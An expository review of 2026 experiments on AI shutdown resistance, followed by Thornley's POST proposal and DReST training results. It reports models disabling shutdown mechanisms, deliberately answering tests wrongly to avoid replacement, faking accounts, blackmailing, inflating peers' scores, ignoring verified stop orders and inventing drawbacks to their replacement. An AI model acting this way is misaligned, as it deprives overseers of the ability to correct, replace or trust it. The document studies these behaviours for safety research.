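*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks of the kind a remote assistant might do. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request more credits, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent has to submit an analysis before the machine it works on goes out of service, and the shortcut is to interfere with the controls that retire the machine.

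Each task has eight versions, which differ in details including whether the rules allow the shortcut, whether it helps, and whether the official procedure works. Each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program scored each run by the final state of the computer, not by what the model said.

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including some in which the rules allowed it. When the rules allowed it, models took it in about 8.1% of runs if it helped and about 0.5% if it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Blocking the official procedure had a larger effect. When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if it didn't, an increase of 15.7 points.

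Models therefore mostly ignored a shortcut that gained them nothing. Under the leverage formula, an agent should treat a shutdown it can't influence the same way. But this is only indirect evidence about shutdown, because most of the shortcuts have nothing to do with staying on. The rules also allowed the useless shortcut, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model that breaks rules to avoid shutdown would stop once breaking them no longer worked.

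Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a follow-up on three tasks, the two Gemini models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure didn't work. This fell to 4 of 18 when they could complete the task by reporting what had stopped them, which left them less to gain from the shortcut. But it fell just as far with only a reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules, so what they stood to gain wasn't the only influence.

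*SurvAIval* deals more directly with decisions about the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues ran 6,944 episodes in which a simulated person left such a decision to an agent, and found self-preservation in 26.4% of them. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent had to decide whether to file a report on its own faulty dose checks, when filing it would get the agent deactivated. The paper defines self-preservation broadly, to include protesting, delaying or preventing shutdown, restriction, replacement or retraining. Rates ranged from 4% of episodes for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the person never got the outcome they needed.

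In 12 of the scenarios, the agent had to carry out the unwelcome step itself, so it could prevent the step by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues also wrote versions in which the step would go ahead unless the agent stopped it. In these versions, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often (35% of episodes versus 30%) but blocked the outcome less often (about 16% versus 24%). They sometimes cancelled the scheduled step but mostly just objected.

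The agents could still avoid these shutdowns, but they now had to act to do so, and fewer managed it. The increase in objections is harder to reconcile with the idea that agents resist only when it is useful, because the simulated person never replied after handing over the decision. But the agents couldn't have known this in advance, and objecting takes so little effort that it may have seemed worth trying.

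In another comparison, agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. The agents seem to have given wrong answers because doing so could prevent this outcome, but the second version removed the threat as well as the incentive to cheat. A version in which the agent faced deletion whatever its score would separate the two effects.

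*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by a different team, comes closer to doing so. It tests ten models in 35 workplace scenarios. Each scenario contains a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to respond improperly, such as access to someone who could cancel the plan. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across the ten models, weighted equally.

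| | With the opportunity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the threat | 24.3% | 8.0% |
| Without the threat | 17.2% | 0.5% |

Among agents that faced a threat, removing the opportunity cut misconduct by two-thirds. This fits the view that agents stop resisting when they have no means to do so. But the leverage formula also predicts that a threat should matter only to an agent that can do something about it, and on average the threat added about 7 points whether or not the agent had the opportunity.

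One likely reason is that removing the opportunity didn't make the threat unavoidable. In the office scenario, an administrative agent learns that it will be shut down on 8 May unless someone logs a reason to keep it. The agent still knows about this exception when the researchers don't mention that a particular administrator can grant an extension. The averages also combine threats to the agent's existence with threats to its goals, tools, reasoning and resources. And the opportunity alone produced a good deal of misconduct, so a lot of what looks like a response to a threat may happen without one.

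In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to prepare a company's annual accounts, and told them they would be dismissed if the company made repeated losses. In five runs per model, none of the models faked the accounts for the two profitable years. For the three years of losses, they faked an average of 35%, 50% and 70% of the reports. The models may have done this to avoid dismissal, but they might also have hidden the losses from their employer if their own positions had been safe.

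### When the end is final

An agent that acts on its incentives should also resist more when it has more to lose from shutdown, as long as it has some leverage. The strongest support comes from the 12 *SurvAIval* scenarios. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, in which the agent kept its configuration and data, the share of episodes in which agents blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. None of the other seven changes to the scenarios had as large an effect.

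A restricted agent can also do more of its work than a deleted one, but the reasons the agents gave suggest that this was not why they resisted less. The share of episodes in which an agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. The recorded reasoning of one model, gpt-oss-120b, changed in the same way. It mentioned the model's own survival in 4% of episodes with the restricted mode, compared with 45% to 67% under the other conditions. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but here they changed along with its behaviour.

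Other experiments found weaker effects or none. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 models a simple task, and some subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete it. According to Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier work, telling a model that it would never run again modestly increased this behaviour, but only in models that already showed it. The review also describes a stronger result from Hopman and colleagues' (2026) study of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues goals its users don't share. Removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated scheming in one model with one prompt.

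| Experiment | What changed | Behaviour counted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SurvAIval* | Restriction instead of deletion | Blocking the outcome | 24% to 12% |
| *Instrumental Choices* | Existential framing added to a critical task | Taking a forbidden shortcut | Down 0.5 points |
| Schlatter and colleagues | The model will never run again | Subverting the shutdown | Modest rise in models that already did it |
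| Hopman and colleagues | Threat of deletion removed | Covert scheming | Nearly eliminated, for one model and prompt |

Part of the disagreement is about what the agent could achieve. In the *Instrumental Choices* comparison, the official procedure worked, so an agent could finish its task without the shortcut. Many of the shortcuts, such as taking another team's credits, also had no obvious effect on whether the agent would be switched off. An agent that cared a great deal about its survival would therefore have had little reason to behave differently from one that didn't. In *SurvAIval*, the person let the agent make a decision that determined what happened to it, and nobody would review what it did.

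The rates in *Instrumental Choices* were also too low to reveal much. The drop of 0.5 percentage points was a difference of one run, from 4 of 210 to 3 of 210. A large rise would have shown up, but a modest one like the one Schlatter and colleagues found could easily have gone unnoticed.

The results also depend on which models are tested. In *SurvAIval*, Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the outcome 39 percentage points less often when the threat was restriction instead of deletion, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed. *Instrumental Choices* didn't test Claude Haiku 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that accounted for most of its cases. The paper's null result on existential framing is therefore about what one would expect from *SurvAIval*'s result for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

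Finally, a model may not treat its shutdown as real. In an earlier experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive 55.1% of the time when it described the situation as real, but only 6.5% of the time when it called the situation a test. A dramatic announcement may therefore provoke a weaker reaction than a plain one, because it sounds invented. But models can show self-preservation even when they suspect a test. In *SurvAIval*, Kimi K3 described the situation as a probable test in its recorded reasoning in 95% of episodes, and still showed self-preservation in 29%.

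### What agents do for things that outlast them

On the second view, an agent that can't avoid shutdown will direct its efforts toward whatever its goal covers after shutdown. *SurvAIval* gives a simple example, in which a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes when the memory held nothing that anyone else needed, and in 54% when it held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.

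The agents seem to have acted to help the people who needed the notes, not to keep themselves running. The result is partly reassuring, since most people wouldn't want the notes destroyed. But the agent only had to tell the user about them, and Zhang and colleagues counted only episodes in which the agent did more, for instance by keeping or copying the memory. So an agent with good intentions can still override someone else's decision, and reducing what the agent itself would lose wouldn't prevent that.

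In a related comparison involving a cost cut, agents had to list the services that a company needed to keep, under a rule that excluded one of them. They protected that service in 51% of episodes when it was the agent itself and in 64% when it was an ordinary tool. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the agents put their own survival first. Across all episodes in which agents preserved themselves, they gave their own fate as the main reason in 37%, the task in 30% and other people in 19%.

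Agents also protect other AI systems from shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by Potter and colleagues with seven models. Each model had to assess another AI system or manage its files, and doing the job properly would get the other system shut down. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all seven did so at significant rates, for example by inflating the other system's scores. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a system it had previously worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and argued that the other system deserved an appeal.

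The models also resisted their own shutdown more when they had a relationship with another system that would outlast them. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another system, compared with 1% when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave the other system without a partner. The second view might instead lead one to expect an agent to accept its own end and help the survivor.

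The experiment doesn't show that the models treated the other system as a successor. The models had no stated goal that the other system could pursue for them, and all seven protected even systems that had been uncooperative. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that has taught models too broad an idea of harm.

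For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues showed 23 models the test scores of a system in use and of a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the replacement. Most models recommended themselves in both roles in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for one version of Grok 4. As the system in use, models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed in the other role.

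The bias was weaker when the researchers described the replacement as a continuation of the model, and stronger when they described it as a competitor. This fits the idea that an agent loses less by shutting down if a successor carries on, and resembles Hao and Ho's finding that models trained to identify with their goal accepted shutdown most readily. But an agent that argues for whichever role it has could produce the same reversals without caring about survival. Models also argued for the replacement when given that role, even though the replacement faces no shutdown. The models only gave advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would do to act on it.

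None of these experiments tested whether an agent works harder for what will remain after it once its own shutdown is unavoidable. They suggest that models act for the benefit of people and other systems, which the second view requires, but not that models shift their efforts when resisting shutdown cannot succeed.

### Unclear orders and unfinished tasks

A rival explanation is that many models resist shutdown because they don't know which instruction to follow. Schlatter and colleagues had models work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He points out that the models were instructed to finish the problems and had no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

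Clearer instructions greatly reduced interference with shutdown. When a user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown should take priority over everything else. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which developers use to set general rules, than in the user's message. With some wordings and placements, models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

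Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tested a similar set-up on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. They told the models clearly that shutting down took priority over the maths, and that the way to do it was to keep asking for the next problem. All three models complied in every run. They also complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and they always complied when the order to shut down came only after they had submitted their answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original behaviour came mainly from conflicting instructions and offered little evidence of a wish to survive.

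One reply is that instrumental reasoning doesn't require a wish to survive. If a model avoids shutdown because it couldn't otherwise finish the maths, it is doing what Omohundro's chess robot does. A clear order to stop may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't anticipate every harmful action that might help with a task. Nanda answers that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can add a rule that overrides them. A goal the model carried from one task to the next would be more dangerous, because such a rule might not control it.

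Both sides seem to be partly right, because the maths experiment is good evidence that some models will work around a shutdown to finish a task, but poor evidence that they have any lasting interest in staying on. If an agent resists only to finish a task, making the shutdown unavoidable would remove its reason to resist, but so would a clear order or the end of the task.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, tested whether clear orders are enough to make models stop. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the right person. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable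 5 each failed at most 0.3% of the time on all three.

Without the signature check, the rates were mostly much higher. On the second set of tasks, Fable 5 went from 0% to 23.0% and Qwen 3.8 27B from 11.7% to 47.5%. An attacker could also send a message telling an agent to stop, so some of the increase may be reasonable caution, and refusal alone isn't evidence of self-preservation. When the researchers hid fake requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

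Yet in the real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the request's signature and found it genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. On all three sets of recordings, failures were rarest when the request included notice that the task had been cancelled. This is more consistent with models trying to finish their tasks than with a general wish to keep running.

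Some models treated an order to stop as a deadline. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles the haste that the second view predicts when an agent can't postpone its end. But the model disobeyed the order by continuing to work. It was also finishing a task that someone had given it, so the example doesn't show haste in pursuit of its own goal.

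*ShutdownMod* provides little evidence about whether agents would try to prevent shutdown requests. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent would count as fully compliant if it persuaded people never to send one. The tests also blocked the commands that models proposed and recorded only each model's response to a single request.

*SurvAIval* gives the best reason to think that unfinished tasks don't fully explain why agents resist. When Zhang and colleagues assured agents that the work would get done without them, the share of episodes in which agents resisted and cited the task fell from 12% to about 6%, but the share in which they cited their own fate didn't change. Replacing deletion with restriction reduced the share citing their own fate but not the share citing the task. If all the resistance came from concern for the task, the two changes would probably affect the same cases. Song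 told Kahn that the prompts in the peer-preservation experiments did not stress the importance of the task.

This evidence is still weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that those experiments can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler responses to how researchers built the scenarios. In the blackmail tests, for example, harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so a model might have treated the situation as a puzzle with one solution. *SurvAIval* partly avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same scenario, but the 12 scenarios behind its main comparisons all follow a similar plot.

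### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary only whether the agent can prevent its shutdown. The closest ones vary how much effort prevention takes, whether the agent knows of a particular opportunity to prevent shutdown, or whether there is a threat at all.

A suitable experiment would independently vary whether the agent can prevent the shutdown and whether anything is at stake for its goal afterwards. Suppose an agent is sorting records that staff will use tonight. The job would take until eight, but the agent reads in a notice that it will be shut down for good at five. In half of the runs, the agent could stay on by changing a setting. In the other half, it could change the same setting just as easily, but it also reads that this has no effect because someone cuts the power by hand. An agent that does nothing shuts down at five in either case, so the two halves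 differ only in whether the agent can prevent the shutdown.

In half of the runs in each condition, another system would continue the project the next day using whatever files the agent had left, and in the other half the project would end that night. Running until eight would help with that night's work in all four versions, so an agent would have some reason to resist shutdown wherever resisting could work.

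Every version would include a clear order not to interfere with the shutdown or try to influence later systems. The agent should also be able to work faster by breaking a minor rule, at the risk that staff notice and make sure it shuts down at five. That risk matters only to an agent that could otherwise have stayed on. Researchers could then count attempts to change the setting, unrequested instructions left for the next system, skipped checks and breaches of the minor rule. The pattern of these counts should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

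| Explanation | If the agent can't prevent the shutdown | If the project continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The reason to resist disappears | Fewer attempts to stay on, and no rise in other misconduct | No further change |
| Efforts shift | Fewer attempts to stay on | More effort to influence the next system, especially if the agent can't stay on |
| The agent has nothing to lose | More breaches of the minor rule | More breaches that could affect the next day's work |
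| Resistance is a habit | About as many attempts to stay on as before | No consistent change |

The experiment would work only if the agent believed the notice. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon false claims in their instructions when they think harder about them, so it would be better to make the notice true by stopping the simulation at five whatever the agent did. Researchers could also ask separate copies of the model, at the same point in the task, how likely the setting was to work. If those copies thought there was a 10% chance, the agent would not believe the shutdown was unavoidable. An agent might also change the setting just to find out whether it worked, so researchers should separately count any change that it immediately reversed.

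An experiment to test whether making shutdown unavoidable reduces resistance would need models and scenarios in which resistance is fairly common. If the rate of attempts fell by half, from 24% to 12%, about 160 independent runs in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate started at 1.9%, as with the forbidden shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, detecting a halving would take about 2,400 runs in each condition.

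Suppose a model tried to stay on equally often in both conditions, even though its copies correctly judged that the setting wouldn't work. Making shutdown harder to avoid would then stop the attempts from succeeding but not make them less frequent. To reduce the attempts, developers would have to change how the model responds to shutdown, most likely through training.

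## Training agents to ignore how long they will run

An agent that sees even a small chance of avoiding shutdown may have a reason to try, and a false belief that it has no chance might not last. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents so that this chance doesn't affect what they do. The coffee robot could know that the lock on the side room works. It would still act as though its shutdown date were outside its control because it wouldn't care about the date, so no one would need to deceive it.

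Thornley presents this as a third line of defence. Developers would first try to build an agent that always does what people want, and then one that is reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both kinds of agent are hard to train, partly because they depend on complicated human wishes, whereas the length of a run is much easier to measure. For example, an agent that stays on by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, but one that stays on by satisfying her is not.

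### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first when it has to choose between them. It lacks a preference if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, up to its shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if:

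- it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
- it lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner will shut it down for good at either noon or six. Under POST, the robot prefers bringing 10 cups by noon to bringing 7 by noon, and 30 cups by six to 27 by six. But if it has to choose between bringing 10 cups before a noon shutdown and 30 cups before a six o'clock shutdown, it picks at random, and it would still do so if the longer run brought 3,000 cups.

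If the robot were indifferent in the ordinary sense, adding a cup to one side would make it prefer that side. Thornley compares the robot to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Such preferences are called incomplete. The theorems showing that agents are rarely neutral about shutdown assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to a POST agent.

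Incomplete preferences can make an agent exploitable. The ice-cream eater might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with a flavor they like less than the one they started with. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself, and so stop satisfying POST. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint once it has traded away mint with chips.

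### From certain lengths to uncertain ones

Each of the robot's actions is a lottery over possible trajectories. It might still be shut down before six if it locks the side room, or run past noon if it leaves the switch alone. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every length some probability whatever it does, because no evidence could change its mind about a length to which it gave zero probability. The agent therefore chooses between lotteries that contain the same lengths with different probabilities, so an agent that picks at random between lengths won't necessarily resist shutdown half the time.

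The first step of the proof extends POST to lotteries. It shows that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths. This requires three conditions:

- Negative Dominance: the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- Acyclicity: its preferences never go round in a circle.
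- Non-Arbitrariness: if it has a preference between any two lotteries that share some lengths but not all, it also has one in the clearest cases, where one option very probably gives a trajectory it prefers to the other's and never gives one it likes less.

Negative Dominance rules out preferences between lotteries with no lengths in common. The other two conditions rule out preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths. Thornley shows this with an example similar to the one below. In this version, the three cases are equally likely, and a two-thirds chance counts as "very probably".

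| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 cups by noon | 3 by noon | 3 by noon |
| B | 2 by noon | 2 by noon | 5 by six |
| C | 1 by noon | 4 by six | 4 by six |
| D | 3 by six | 3 by six | 3 by six |
| E | 5 by noon | 2 by six | 2 by six |
| F | 4 by noon | 4 by noon | 1 by six |

Each option brings more cups than the next in two cases, and in the third the lengths differ. The same is true of F and A. An agent with preferences in the clearest cases would therefore prefer A to B, B to C and so on back to A, which Acyclicity forbids. Longer cycles give the same result if "very probably" is defined more strictly. Non-Arbitrariness is the least obvious of the conditions, because a trained agent might have one stray preference and no others like it. But Thornley notes that developers could also train agents directly to have no preferences between such lotteries.

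The next condition is If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. If an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the server to bias the wheel. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach this, because an agent that bribed a barista to hand it one of two identical coffees would waste its user's money.

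Together, these results imply a condition Thornley calls Neutrality. If one lottery is at least as good as another at every length, and better at some length, the agent always picks the first, however likely each length is.

In the original coffee example, locking the side room cut the chance of shutdown at noon from 0.5 to 0.1 but lost the robot 3 cups. Suppose the robot would otherwise bring 10 cups in the morning and 20 in the afternoon. A robot that leaves the switch alone brings 10 cups if it shuts down at noon and 30 if it shuts down at six. A robot that locks the room brings 7 or 27. A standard agent that maximises expected cups locks the room, because that brings 25 cups on average instead of 20. A neutral agent leaves the switch alone, because that brings 3 more cups whether it shuts down at noon or at six. In the leverage formula, it acts as though g − f were zero, which leaves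 only the loss C.

A final condition, Maximality, covers choices among more than two options. The agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and it picks at random among the rest. A neutral agent therefore never resists shutdown when not resisting would serve it at least as well at every length and better at some. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds, because resisting uses up resources. One exception is accidental resistance, where an agent might, for example, build a factory on top of its off switch because the site is convenient, and lose nothing by blocking the switch. Having several ways to shut the agent down would make this much less likely to matter.

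### Weighing short runs against long ones

Neutrality doesn't determine which option to choose when one is better at some lengths and worse at others. If the robot spends part of the morning building a bigger tray, it might bring 4 cups by noon but 40 by six, compared with 10 and 30 without the tray.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let X₁ be what option X gives if the agent runs for the shortest possible length, X₂ what it gives at the next length, and so on, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the agent's utilities at those lengths. The agent picks the option with the highest total

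u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + …

The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in this sum.

If the agent's preferences at a single length satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, it has utilities at that length. Comparing utilities across lengths requires a common scale, and Thornley adapts an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey to set one. Suppose the agent has to choose between two fair coin tosses. On the first, it brings 1 cup by noon if the coin lands heads and none by six if it lands tails. On the second, it brings none by noon if the coin lands heads and 1 by six if it lands tails. If the agent is indifferent between the tosses, an extra cup counts equally at both lengths. Developers can set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between such pairs of tosses.

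The proof also requires that the agent's preferences be transitive, and that the agent stay indifferent when one part of a lottery is replaced by something that it finds equally good and that has the same probability of each length. For the tray, the proof goes as follows.

1. Compare the tray (4 cups by noon or 40 by six) with a slightly worse lottery that gives 4 or 39, each length being equally likely. By Neutrality, the robot prefers the tray.
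2. Move 7 cups in the worse lottery from the long run to the short one, giving 11 or 32. Because a cup counts equally at both lengths, the robot is indifferent to the change.
3. Compare the result with working without a tray (10 or 30). It is better at both lengths, so the robot prefers it.
4. By transitivity, the robot prefers building the tray to working without it.

The same method takes more steps when there are more lengths. The table compares a standard agent, which maximises expected cups, with a Neutrality+ agent, which gives the two lengths equal weight.

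| What the robot does | Chance of shutdown at noon | Cups by noon | Cups by six | Value to a standard agent | Value to a Neutrality+ agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just brings coffee | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Locks the side room | 0.1 | 7 | 27 | 25 | 17 |
| Builds the tray | 0.5 | 4 | 40 | 22 | 22 |

The standard agent locks the room and the Neutrality+ agent builds the tray.

The weights can be unequal. If developers want the robot to act as though a run until six were nine times as likely as one until noon, they can make a cup count one-ninth as much in the shorter run. But training fixes these weights, so a Neutrality+ agent differs from one that believes it can't influence its shutdown. Suppose the owner announces that she is 90% likely to come at noon. The robot would then average 7.6 cups with the tray and 12 without it. An agent that believed the shutdown time was outside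 its control would take the news into account and skip the tray, while the Neutrality+ agent would still build it.

### A reward for varying the length of runs

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, test a way of training agents to satisfy POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent repeats the same task many times, and each run earns less if earlier runs in the group had the same length. In their experiments, the task is to collect coins in a gridworld, a small maze made of square cells. On the ith run, a coin of value c earns

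λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the group that had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the largest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m stops long runs from earning more just because the agent has more time to collect coins.

If λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the first ten runs were all long, another long run earns 0.59 times the basic reward and a short one earns 1.69 times. The agent can't alternate between lengths, because it can't tell which run it is on or remember what it did before. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often and to collect as much as possible at whichever length it has chosen.

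They use two scores to measure this. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l).

The sum runs over the possible lengths l. Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, E(C | l) is the value of the coins it can then expect to collect, and the maximum is what the best policy would collect at that length. The Neutrality score, which is distinct from the condition of the same name, measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths:

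Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l).

With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

### Results in gridworlds

In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more, and the agent can collect coins worth 1, 2 or 3. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 runs. The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. The DReST agents scored 0.99 for Neutrality and 0.90 for Usefulness, while the ordinary agents scored 0.20 and 0.94.

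Outside a gridworld, developers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore trained agents without dividing by m, in a gridworld where one coin was worth 1 and the other between 0.01 and 100. When the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, the Neutrality score stayed above 0.5, which means the agents chose the rarer length at least 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough.

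These agents used simple lookup tables, and the researchers tested them in the same gridworlds they had trained in. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on new ones. They used two common training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents for 100 million steps with each combination of algorithm and reward.

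| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that split its choices 79 to 21 in every gridworld would get a Neutrality score of about 0.75. The DReST agents were 11% and 17% more useful than the ordinary ones, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents did better in the gridworlds used for training, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stopped the DReST agents from fitting those gridworlds too closely. Agents learned to collect coins about as quickly with DReST as without it.

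### Results in language models

The gridworld agents chose directly how long to run. Thornley's proof is about what such an agent will do when it can only change the probability of each length. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this in two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned them on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option at both a short and a long length. On new tasks, the probability that Qwen chose a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and both models almost always chose the better option for the length they picked.

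The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts with the same structure as the robot's choice about the lock. In these prompts, influencing the shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every run length. The models had not seen prompts of this kind in training.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
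| Qwen, before DReST | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after | 22.7% | 0.0% |

This supports Thornley's prediction that training for POST makes agents less willing to give something up to influence their shutdown. But a fully neutral agent would never do so. If Qwen made ten independent choices like these at its average rate, it would have a 97% chance of influencing its shutdown at least once. Always taking the model's most likely answer would nearly eliminate the problem on these prompts, though agents often sample their answers at random.

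The models might also have learned to avoid any option that mentions influencing shutdown. Qwen's other results count against this. It favoured influencing shutdown when that improved the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when it didn't affect those scores. Llama was reluctant in both cases, so it seems to have learned something cruder. An earlier version of the experiment used a smaller Llama model and described the influence as being over a human overseer. In that version, DReST reduced the rate from 91% to 47%.

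### The tax-dodger objection

Thorstad compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he would rather have kept the money whether or not he is jailed. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent similarly does as well as it can for each length of time it might run, and ignores its influence over how long it runs.

Thorstad's main concern is that this training makes the agent less useful. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Suppose the agent can collect 1 coin in a two-step run and 100 in a five-step run. An ordinary agent presses the button every time and collects 100, while an agent that presses it half the time averages 50.5. Both score 1 for Usefulness, because that score compares each agent only with the best it could have done at the length it chose. The first DReST experiment has the same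 problem on a smaller scale. An agent that takes the 3-coin and the 2-coin equally often averages 2.5 per run, compared with 3 for an agent that always presses the button.

Thornley anticipates the comparison with a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not someone smashes your windshield, you would rather have kept the money. But refusing is a mistake, because paying makes damage much less likely and you would gladly give up $10 to avoid it. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards, though the owner still gets fewer coins.

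His case for usefulness is stronger. Outside a gridworld, every action leaves every length possible, so the agent doesn't choose between lengths at random. A Neutrality+ agent would act much like a person certain that nothing they did could affect when they died. Such a person might still save money and look after their health. If early shutdown is unlikely and developers have set the weights to match, the agent will make long-term investments like the tray.

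The agent can also avoid damage. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a robot wrecked by a car hasn't shut down. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once, with a 50% chance of doing 4 units of work and a 50% chance of being wrecked and doing none, or wait for a gap and be sure of doing 3. The shutdown signal comes at the same time either way, so the robot waits because that gives more expected work. But the definition also gives the robot a reason to stop people from cutting its power without sending the signal, or from pausing it for long.

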